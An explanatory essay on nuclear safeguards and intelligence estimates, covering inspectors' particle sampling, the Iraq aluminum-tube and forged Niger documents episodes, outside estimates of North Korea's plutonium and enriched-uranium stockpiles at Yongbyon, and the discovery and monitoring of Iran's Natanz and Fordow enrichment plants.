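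Suppose that a cloth carries 1,000 uranium grains of equal size. One is 90 percent uranium-235 and the rest are natural uranium. The average is

(999 × 0.71 + 1 × 90) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.80 percent

A bulk result of 0.80 percent uranium-235 could come from natural uranium mixed with either a single grain of weapon-grade uranium or slightly enriched reactor fuel. Particle analysis would reveal the weapon-grade grain if there was one.

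Inspectors could not determine from that grain how much the state had produced, or even whether it had produced any there, because dust travels on people and equipment. In Iraq, an American scientist apparently contaminated several sites with particles from his home laboratory. The method also requires access to the building or its surroundings, which an intelligence service rarely has. But inspectors can use the method to disprove a cover story, and they later used it to challenge declarations by North Korea and Iran.

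### The Additional Protocol

Sampling at declared sites was not enough to find a plant like Tarmiya. After the Iraqi discoveries, the IAEA's director general told its board that the agency needed more information, access to any relevant location, and firm support from the UN Security Council, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1994). In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement.

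Under the protocol, a state also reports its uranium mines, its enrichment and reprocessing research, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already inspecting, and can take swipe samples. Under these rules, they could have entered the other three quarters of the Tuwaitha site.

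The IAEA now checks whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. Its analysts compare the declaration with satellite images, trade data and scientific publications, and they accept tips from national intelligence agencies.

Baker found no known major failure of safeguards where the protocol was in force, but an undiscovered failure would not appear in that record. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline to adopt it.

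### The aluminum tubes

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 after Saddam Hussein obstructed their work. At the end of 2000, American intelligence agencies still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. In March 2001, they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminum alloy, 7075-T6, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad.

The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, thought they were for 81-millimeter artillery rockets. The tubes had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those in rockets Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996.

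The aluminum tubes were also poor material for centrifuges. The Energy Department considered them too narrow and too thick-walled. A centrifuge that Iraq had built before 1991 could do four to five times as much separation as one made from the tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the tube-based centrifuges to make one bomb a year, and it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*, the specialists pointed out that Iraq would also have needed huge numbers of other centrifuge parts, and nobody had seen it looking for them.

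The CIA relied partly on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose rocket analysts said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Those analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, which Iraq had probably copied from the Italian Medusa. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications, but the agency declined in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

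Other supposed evidence was just as weak. Iraq was willing to pay up to $17.50 per tube, which seemed high enough to show that the tubes were for something important, but an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, which the CIA dismissed as a cover story. Iraq would have said this either way, so its statement was no evidence for centrifuges.

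In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with that conclusion. The Energy Department rejected the centrifuge theory but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the program, citing attempts to buy magnets and machinery, movements of scientists and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Its representative later told the WMD Commission that there had been no political pressure but that the department had not wanted to deny the program's existence just before a war.

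### The forged uranium documents

The main report about African uranium came from a foreign intelligence service, which said that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the supposed deal, and the State Department's intelligence bureau soon warned that they might be forged. The CIA had still not checked them when Bush cited British intelligence about African uranium in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003.

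The IAEA recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They contained forged signatures, wrong official titles and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. On 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were "not authentic", as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

### What inspectors found before the war

Inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By late January they had carried out 139 inspections at about 106 locations, according to a United Nations record. They found no sign of nuclear work in the buildings Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998. American analysts had noticed construction at one suspect site in satellite images but could not tell what it was for.

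According to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003), ElBaradei said in January that with Iraqi cooperation the IAEA could give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no weapons program. In March, before the invasion began on the 20th, he reported no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its program, and no indication that the tubes were for centrifuges. Inspectors could still have missed a small laboratory or design work on paper, but a plant with thousands of centrifuges would have been much harder to hide.

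### The official reviews

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and interviewed its scientists. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and wanted the tubes for rockets. Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting rougher ones made at home. The group attributed this inconsistency mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of blame if the rockets failed. Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and was using them to make rockets.

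The WMD Commission accepted that Iraq's history of deception gave analysts reason to be suspicious, but it blamed them for turning the suspicion into a presumption and then demanding proof that Iraq had no program. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments, although it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

Analysts' discovery in 1991 that they had missed Iraq's nuclear program contributed directly to their error in 2002. In 1990 they had seen no coordinated program and concluded that Iraq was far from a bomb. In 2002 they again had little evidence, but the CIA suggested that this was partly because Iraq was hiding its work so well. Analysts could have tested that explanation by checking whether anyone had found signs of what even a hidden centrifuge program would need, such as bearings, motors and a supply of uranium gas. By March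 2005 the CIA's analysts accepted that the tubes had most likely been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a correction.

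## Yongbyon: estimating a plutonium and uranium stockpile from outside

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in April 2009 and has not let them back. Analysts could doubt whether Iraq had a nuclear weapons program, but North Korea has tested six weapons, so the dispute is about how much fissile material it has. Its main nuclear site, Yongbyon, is about 100 kilometers north of Pyongyang and has a reactor that makes plutonium, a reprocessing plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, and at least two buildings for enriching uranium. Outsiders can estimate the plutonium fairly well because a reactor gives off a lot of heat, but their estimates of highly enriched uranium have differed by a factor of seven.

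### Plutonium from a reactor's heat

The fissions that heat a reactor also supply the neutrons that make plutonium, so the amount of plutonium is roughly proportional to the total heat. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives a rule for reactors of the Yongbyon type, which use graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry off the heat:

plutonium in grams ≈ thermal power in megawatts × days at full power × 0.9

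The factor of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day can be off by up to 10 percent. It applies only to weapon-grade plutonium, because a good part of the plutonium itself splits in fuel that stays in the reactor much longer.

North Korea calls its small reactor a 5-megawatt plant, but that is the electrical output. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, assumed a thermal power of 20 to 25 megawatts and the equivalent of full power on 70 to 80 percent of days. One production campaign ran from August 2013 to October 2015, or about 790 days. The formula gives

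low: 20 × (0.70 × 790) × 0.9 ≈ 10,000 grams, or 10 kilograms

high: 25 × (0.80 × 790) × 0.9 ≈ 14,200 grams, or 14.2 kilograms

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt simulated the reactor core in detail and got nearly the same range, 10.1 to 14.1 kilograms. They then added up the output of five campaigns between 1986 and 2018 and subtracted what North Korea had probably lost or used.

| Step | Plutonium (kg) |
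|---|---|
| Produced by 2020 | 77.0 |
| Lost in reprocessing (10 percent) | −7.7 |
| Lost in making metal (10 percent of the rest) | −6.9 |
| Used in tests | −22 |
| Left in 2020 | 40.4 |

The result is uncertain by about 8 kilograms either way. The amount of plutonium used in tests is a guess of 6 kilograms each in 2006 and 2009, 5 kilograms each in January 2016 and September 2017, and none in the other two, which are assumed to have used only uranium. If those two had also used 5 kilograms of plutonium each, only about 30 kilograms would be left.

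### Counting the days

Analysts check satellite images for cooling water flowing into the river and steam from the turbine building. Both are easier to see in winter. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) describes an image from 5 December 2025 that shows hot water leaving the small reactor and melted snow around the outlet of a newer reactor nearby.

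With enough images, analysts can also find the days when the reactor was off. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) lists eleven shutdowns of a few days each in a year, and one of up to 26 days. A longer shutdown suggests refueling. NK News reported that the IAEA saw a shutdown of about 60 days in 2024 and judged it long enough to load new fuel. *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025), published by 38 North, a website that analyzes satellite images of North Korea, describes what seems to be the same shutdown as three months long. The extra 30 days would change the plutonium estimate by only about 0.6 kilograms.

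The reactor's power matters more. Assuming 25 megawatts instead of 20 raises every result by a quarter, and the outflow shows that the reactor is running but not at what power. Thermal images could help estimate it. The encyclopedia site Knowledge (XXG) mentions an analysis of infrared images from September 2016 to June 2017 that suggested the reactor was idle or running at low power. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt had assumed fairly steady operation from early 2016 to March 2018. If the infrared analysis is right, about a third of the 12.8 kilograms they calculated for that campaign may never have been produced.

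Analysts also watch the Radiochemical Laboratory for signs of reprocessing. A coal-burning plant supplies its steam, and smoke from the plant's stack has often accompanied reprocessing. Chemical deliveries and trucks at the spent fuel building are further clues. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, the steam plant ran on and off in the summer of 2023, which the IAEA attributed to waste treatment or maintenance. In 2025 the plant ran almost continuously from late January, and Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, called this consistent with reprocessing fuel from the reactor's sixth operating cycle.

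Burkhard and Bridges think North Korea separated 4 to 6 kilograms of plutonium in 2025, which would bring the stock to about 45 kilograms. That is low for a cycle of about three years. With the assumptions used above, the formula gives 14 to 20 kilograms, which would put the stock over 50 kilograms even after losses. Burkhard and Bridges consider their figure reasonable for such an old reactor, but nobody outside North Korea knows how much power it still produces.

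Other published figures also differ. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* gives about 40 kilograms of plutonium as of 2024, while NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* gives 66 to 81. NTI's range is closer to de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's estimate of the total the reactor had produced than to their estimate of what was left.

In November 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the small reactor was probably still in its seventh cycle, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). That cycle began in October 2024. If the reactor has run as well as it did a decade ago, its fuel now holds another 10 to 14 kilograms of plutonium.

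The newer reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water, could eventually matter more. In December 2023, the IAEA concluded that it had started up, based on steam rising from its outflow and ice melting in the river. Its nominal thermal power is 100 megawatts, and Burkhard and Bridges estimate that it could make up to about 20 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. But they do not know its actual power, or whether North Korea can reprocess its fuel.

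### The 100 grams of 1992

Inspectors once got into the Radiochemical Laboratory. In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. It reported separating about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, supposedly from a few damaged fuel rods. Inspectors sampled the waste and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle purified plutonium.

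The wipes could be dated, much as Tracerlab had dated the debris from Joe-1. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero. After t years,

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

In mid-1992, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would be about 0.05 for plutonium separated one year earlier, 0.10 for two years and 0.16 for three. If North Korea had told the truth, all the samples should have shown about the same age. Instead they pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

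The share of plutonium-240 also differed between the product and the waste. It should be the same in both if they came from the same fuel, so North Korea had probably processed other fuel as well. The fuel also seemed to have been irradiated for longer, or at higher power, than North Korea claimed.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed for uneven conditions inside the reactor. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the ones from the glove boxes.

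The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Albright calculated from the isotopes that each tonne of fuel held 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium, but he needed other evidence for the number of tonnes. American intelligence knew of a reactor shutdown in 1989 that lasted about 70 days. Albright compared the reactor with similar British ones and concluded that workers could have removed at least half the core in that time. Half to all of the core, 25 to 50 tonnes, would have contained 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. But the IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared fuel came from this reactor or from a research reactor that the Soviet Union had supplied. If it came from the research reactor, the discrepancy might be only a few tens of grams.

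In the fall of 1992, member states began giving the IAEA information about two hidden waste sites. The agency had received no such leads about Iraq before the Gulf War. American satellite photographs taken over many years showed one of them, an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes typical of waste stores next to Soviet-supplied reactors. In later photographs, earth and landscaping covered the site. The other was a two-story building near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Workers had piled earth around its lower floor, hiding it, and trenches that might have held pipes had once connected the building to the laboratory.

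IAEA inspectors had visited the building in September, before they had this information, and had seen one story and no sign of a basement. When the agency asked to go back and take samples from below the floor, North Korea refused, saying that both places were military sites and that the request relied on espionage. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded special inspections, invoking a power it had never used in Iraq. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the withdrawal in June.

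Inspectors had a second chance to settle the question in 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. They wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions and take measurements that would show whether those rods had been there since 1986. North Korea had said unloading would take two months, but it finished in less than one by using a second machine that Western intelligence had not known about. Once the rods were in the storage pond, the inspectors could no longer tell where each had been.

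The missing plutonium still affects current estimates. If North Korea secretly replaced the whole core in 1989, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt's figure for 2020 rises from 40.4 to 45.7 kilograms. They propose sampling the reactor's original graphite. Neutrons slowly change the isotopes of trace elements in it, so inspectors could use the samples to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime. Researchers have demonstrated the method at a British reactor, but inspectors would need access to use it at Yongbyon. They also could not determine from the graphite how much plutonium North Korea had separated or used up.

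In March 2023 the IAEA saw that workers had removed soil and plants from a waste store north of the Radiochemical Laboratory, exposing tanks for liquid waste and compartments for solid waste. The store sounds like the outdoor site in the old photographs, but the IAEA does not connect the two in its report.

### The centrifuge halls

Uranium is harder to estimate because a centrifuge plant has no reactor-sized flow of heat. In November 2010 North Korea surprised Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, by showing him a finished centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. His hosts said it had 2,000 centrifuges and made low-enriched fuel for the newer reactor. They put its capacity at 8,000 separative work units a year. A separative work unit, or SWU, measures the effort of enrichment. Making a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 190 SWU if the waste still contains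 0.3 percent uranium-235. The hall could therefore make

8,000 ÷ 190 ≈ 42 kilograms a year

or none, if his hosts were telling the truth about the fuel. The Institute for Science and International Security (2012) accordingly gave a lower bound of zero for North Korea's weapon-grade uranium.

Since then, analysts have mostly watched the buildings grow. The hall's floor space doubled in 2013, and the number of cooling units outside rose from three to six. Centrifuges need a constant temperature, so cooling units are a useful clue, as they are at data centers. But North Korea removed all six in 2020 and 2021. The plant seems to have kept running, and Burkhard and Bridges do not know how it is now cooled. North Korea added an annex in 2021 and 2022. It began another extension in mid-September 2026 and finished the exterior by late October.

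Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, has a building of 115 by 48 meters inside a security fence. The IAEA was cautious about its purpose for years and wrote in 2024 only that it "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon enrichment plant. That September, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a centrifuge hall. *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*, by VERTIC, a London group that studies how to verify treaties, identifies the hall as Kangson. By 2025 Grossi was also calling Kangson an enrichment plant.

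Analysts then used what they knew of Kangson to recognize another plant. A satellite image from December 2024 showed a grid of holes in the ground near the Radiochemical Laboratory, 38 North reported. Over the next six months, a building went up there that measured 117 by 45 meters, almost the same size as the one at Kangson, and had a similar layout. Cooling units, a new power supply and a high wall followed. In June 2026 Kim visited a new centrifuge hall, and state media again published photographs without giving the location. The IAEA compared them with satellite images from before the roof went on and concluded that the hall was in the new building. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), the agency's 28 August report said there was room for up to 28 cascades, which are groups of connected centrifuges. The IAEA also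 reported signs that an annex at Kangson had started operating in January.

North Korea may have more enrichment plants. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong as a third suspected location. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four plants, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

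### How much uranium

Estimates of the number of centrifuges in the new hall differ by a factor of two, even with photographs from inside it. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,600, while Shin's *Analysis of New DPRK Enrichment Facility*, written for VERTIC, counts about 9,184. Both estimates assume 28 cascades, but the first assumes about 164 machines in each and the second about 328.

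Their estimates of the hall's output are much closer. 38 North gives 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, and Shin gives about 160. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Shin's calculation has more centrifuges with a lower output from each. At 190 SWU per kilogram, Shin's figures imply about 3.3 SWU a year from each centrifuge, while the figures in 38 North imply 4 to 8.

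For the plants that existed in 2025, VERTIC estimated 10,000 to 13,000 working centrifuges, each producing 3.7 to 4.7 SWU a year. It based the performance on the machines' outward resemblance to a known type, the G-2, and to what Hecker had described. If all of them made weapon-grade uranium, the total would be

low: 10,000 × 3.7 ÷ 190 ≈ 195 kilograms a year

high: 13,000 × 4.7 ÷ 190 ≈ 320 kilograms a year

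That is a large assumption. The cascades in the photographs look like designs for low-enriched uranium. VERTIC points out that other cascades may not have been photographed, or that North Korea could enrich the uranium further by passing it through the same cascades again. Nobody outside North Korea knows how much of the enrichment capacity has gone into making reactor fuel, or how often the centrifuges have stopped.

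To estimate a stockpile from yearly output, analysts must also guess when each hall started, so published totals vary widely. Arab News' *North Korea could have up to 2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium* (2025) reports the South Korean minister's figure, and Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea's largest nuclear expansion yet* gives the latest estimate from Grant Christopher, an analyst at VERTIC.

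| Estimate of highly enriched uranium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| VERTIC, for the end of 2023 | 0.28 to 2.1 |
| International Panel on Fissile Materials | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| South Korea's unification minister, September 2025 | Up to 2 |
| VERTIC, for the end of 2025 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Christopher, 2026 | About 2.1 |

VERTIC's second estimate has a narrower range than its first, partly because the photographs showed centrifuges standing closer together than VERTIC had assumed. The second estimate also keeps only one set of the earlier scenarios, so its range leaves out some of the earlier uncertainty. The International Panel on Fissile Materials is more skeptical and still says there is no firm evidence that North Korea has made highly enriched uranium.

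Christopher's estimate of 2.1 tonnes would be about 75 significant quantities. VERTIC expects the new hall to raise output to about 375 kilograms a year, which would add another 13 significant quantities each year.

Estimates of the arsenal look even further apart. The Federation of American Scientists put it at about 60 warheads in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* reports that a researcher at a South Korean defense institute estimated 127 to 150. Some of this gap may come from what each is counting. The South Korean researcher based the estimate on fissile material production. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also estimates about 60 warheads, but thinks North Korea has enough fissile material for at least 90 more. Those 90 would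 bring the total to about 150, the top of the South Korean range.

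## Iran: finding enrichment plants and losing track of uranium

Iran built two uranium enrichment plants in secret, and foreign governments learned of both before they were running. Inspectors then measured the plants' output for years, in far more detail than anyone has in North Korea. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and they no longer know how much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium is left or where it is.

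### Why centrifuge plants are hard to find

A gaseous diffusion plant like the one at Lanzhou is big because each stage separates very little. A stage's separation factor is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in its enriched stream, divided by the same ratio in its waste. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp, writing in Physics Today (2008), give a factor of at most 1.004 for gaseous diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. In an efficiently arranged plant, each stage multiplies the ratio by about the square root of this factor. Going from natural uranium to 90 percent, a 1,250-fold increase in the ratio, takes

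gaseous diffusion: ln(1,250) ÷ ln(√1.004) ≈ 3,600 stages

centrifuges: ln(1,250) ÷ ln(√1.5) ≈ 35 stages

One centrifuge processes only milligrams of gas per second, so each stage needs many of them side by side, but the plant can still be small. In *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, Habib (2007) considers a plant with 1,000 centrifuges of a Pakistani type, the P-2. It would take up about 500 square meters of floor, use about 200 kilowatts of power, and make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, slightly less than a significant quantity.

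The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had about 350 times as much floor space as Habib's centrifuge plant. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as writing that the Oak Ridge plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit in 1945. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for one bomb a year gives off at least 200 times as much heat as Habib's plant.

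The heat is also spread thinly. Wood and his colleagues put a typical centrifuge plant at 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a food service business, and a diffusion plant at 10,000. Habib's figures imply 400 for the small plant, still unremarkable. Even for very large diffusion plants, *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (2001) found that operators could defeat thermal images too easily for inspectors to rely on them alone.

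Very little uranium escapes either, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure and leaks mostly draw air in. According to *Physics Today*, nobody could detect the traces from more than a few kilometers away.

Habib calculated whether a magnetic sensor could pick up the centrifuges' electric motors. The main obstacle is background noise from lightning. The ranges below depend on how noisy the location is and on whether the motors have aluminum casings.

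| Centrifuges | No casing | 10 mm casing | 50 mm casing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 650 m to 1.4 km | 40 to 100 m | Under 10 m |
| 1,000 | 1 to 2.1 km | 70 to 150 m | Under 10 m |
| 10,000 | 1.4 to 3.1 km | 100 to 220 m | Under 10 m |

A plant with a hundred times as many machines is detectable from only about twice as far away, because the field weakens with the cube of the distance. These methods can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building but are of little use for searching a country.

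*Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols* (Kemp, 2008) proposed searching instead for conversion plants, which make the uranium gas that centrifuges need. When this gas escapes, it reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a dust that comes only from uranium processing. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp imagines a network of cheap solar-powered detectors across a country. Inspectors would use weather data to trace any dust back to a few buildings, then ask to enter them. Nobody has built detectors that are sensitive and cheap enough. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) warned that simple countermeasures might defeat such systems, so long-term verification would have to rely on other methods.

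### Kemp's argument and the replies to it

Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling technology and materials. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) argues that this no longer works, because nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. Kemp estimated that a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million and need only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians.

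Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. States still need to be able to run a research program, which Libya and possibly Iraq could not do well. Because centrifuge plants are also hard to detect, Kemp wants governments to focus on states' reasons for wanting the bomb, by reducing threats to their security and the prestige of nuclear weapons.

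A state can also build centrifuges openly, to fuel power reactors. By Habib's figures, fueling one large reactor takes about 110,000 separative work units a year, enough to produce about 20 significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium instead.

Montgomery replies in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the spread of centrifuges slowed the spread of weapons. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs from the European company Urenco and later sold parts and drawings to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and the buyers lacked the know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work. Because the customers all needed the same parts, intelligence agencies also knew what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a shipment on the German-owned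 ship BBC China.

Montgomery's evidence mostly concerns states that bought a difficult design, while Kemp's argument is about simple machines that a state makes itself. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to develop, compared with an average of two years for simple homegrown ones. The Khan case shows that states may choose the harder route, but it doesn't rule out the easier one. A state that took the easier route would also make fewer foreign purchases that others could detect.

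Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), gives supply controls more credit. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. Gheorghe attributes the decline to the great powers, which became better at limiting what suppliers could sell. Kemp would point to countries such as Sweden and Italy, which developed centrifuges but did not build weapons. The counts fit both explanations, because states' reasons for wanting the bomb changed over the same decades.

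In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) suggest that AI could weaken Montgomery's reply by supplying some of the practical know-how that buyers lacked. Their model of the contest between hiding and detection gives detection a starting score of 50 and hiding 20, but these numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

### Natanz

Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987. In August 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that the government was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The Institute for Science and International Security used the group's information to find the sites and buy commercial satellite images of them. In December its analyst Corey Hinderstein was the first to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant.

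Lewis (2007) disputes the common view, shared by Habib, that the opposition group found Natanz. He cites a December 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American intelligence had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on satellite images and procurement data. The United States gave the IAEA the exact coordinates in mid-2002, a few weeks before the group's press conference. The group also got the plant's purpose wrong, saying it would produce fuel.

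Lewis suggests in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) that someone leaked the American information to the NCRI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the group's information came from Israeli intelligence. Hibbs's account appeared only after the announcement, but it describes a specific briefing that the IAEA could have denied.

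Satellites contributed a lot at Natanz because Iran dug two enormous pits for its underground halls, and the Americans watched the digging. The images showed the size of the project but not its purpose. Procurement data helped identify the purpose, though it is unclear how much of that data came from human sources. Iran later covered the halls with concrete and earth, so an analyst who first looked at the site after that would have seen much less.

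Iran may not have broken the rules it then followed by building Natanz in secret, because they required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But it also had to report any enrichment experiments, and it said it had done none with nuclear material.

### Highly enriched particles from imported parts

In 2003 the IAEA took environmental samples at the pilot plant at Natanz and found particles of highly enriched uranium. On 11 June the agency told Iran that the particles did not fit Iran's declarations (IAEA, 2003). Inspectors also wanted to sample the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had developed centrifuges. Iran did not let them until August, after it had extensively refitted the building. The IAEA still found particles of highly enriched and low-enriched uranium there.

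Either Iran had secretly made highly enriched uranium, or the particles had come from somewhere else. Iran said it had bought contaminated equipment abroad, according to PBS (2003). This contradicted its earlier claim that its centrifuge program was homegrown. Later that year it admitted it had tested centrifuges with small amounts of uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

Pakistan eventually let the IAEA sample centrifuge parts like those Khan's network had sold, so that inspectors could compare them with the particles from Iran. In September 2005 the agency reported that the results tended to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched particles. The swipes had therefore raised a false alarm about weapon-grade production, but the investigation exposed both the foreign supply network and the undeclared tests. It took more than two years and needed the cooperation of Pakistan, which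 was not under investigation.

### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that the plant, now usually called Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had followed the project for years.

American intelligence may have watched the site without knowing what it was. According to an Inter Press Service story carried by Common Dreams (2009), it had kept the site under constant surveillance, along with many others, because of tunnels in the mountainside. But its 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear program mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment plant, according to a source familiar with the full text. By 2009 analysts must have had more than photographs of the tunnels, perhaps a source inside the project, intercepted messages or purchase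 records, but the United States has not published this evidence.

Satellite images were more useful for checking Iran's account afterward. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, but commercial images bought by the IAEA showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

Fordow's size was also suspicious. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and Iran's early machines were based on a Pakistani type that Habib rates at 1 to 3 separative work units a year. With a total capacity of 3,000 to 9,000 units a year, the plant would have needed 12 to 37 years to make one year's fuel for a large power reactor, but it could have made 16 to 47 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium each year. Iran said it wanted a backup in case someone bombed Natanz.

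Kemp told *MIT News* in 2018 that the most powerful insights into Iran's program had come from traditional intelligence rather than IAEA inspections. Governments probably did find the two plants that way, but intelligence agencies could not have measured what the plants produced without inspectors inside them.

### Monitoring under the 2015 deal

A centrifuge plant can switch quickly from making reactor fuel to making weapon material. Each machine holds only a few grams of gas, so operators can flush the gas out in less than an hour. If they then feed low-enriched uranium back through the same machines, they can begin to make highly enriched uranium within days, so inspectors who visit only occasionally could arrive too late.

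In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit enrichment to 3.67 percent, keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium, and stop enriching at Fordow for 15 years. The IAEA put seals on stored centrifuges and other equipment so that nobody could use them unnoticed, and some of the seals reported their status electronically. Cameras watched the plants and the workshops that made centrifuge rotors, because Iran could otherwise have built extra centrifuges for a hidden plant. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified. By June 2018 inspectors had used the protocol to make at least 60 visits to places outside the declared nuclear program.

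The agency also fitted an online enrichment monitor to pipes at Natanz. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a particular energy, so a detector beside the pipe can measure how much of it is in the gas. Pressure and temperature show how much gas there is in total. The enrichment is then proportional to

gamma rays counted per second × temperature ÷ pressure

Suppose the monitor reads 3.5 percent and the count then rises by 20 percent. If the pressure and temperature have not changed, the enrichment is now 4.2 percent, above the limit. If the pressure has also risen by 20 percent, the pipe holds more gas at the same enrichment.

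The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and allowing the extra monitoring. Some cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it had the cameras removed.

The IAEA then lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to material or equipment between inspections. Its inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making. New cameras could not recover the missing record. Even if inspectors counted every centrifuge at the declared plants, they could not tell whether there were others elsewhere.

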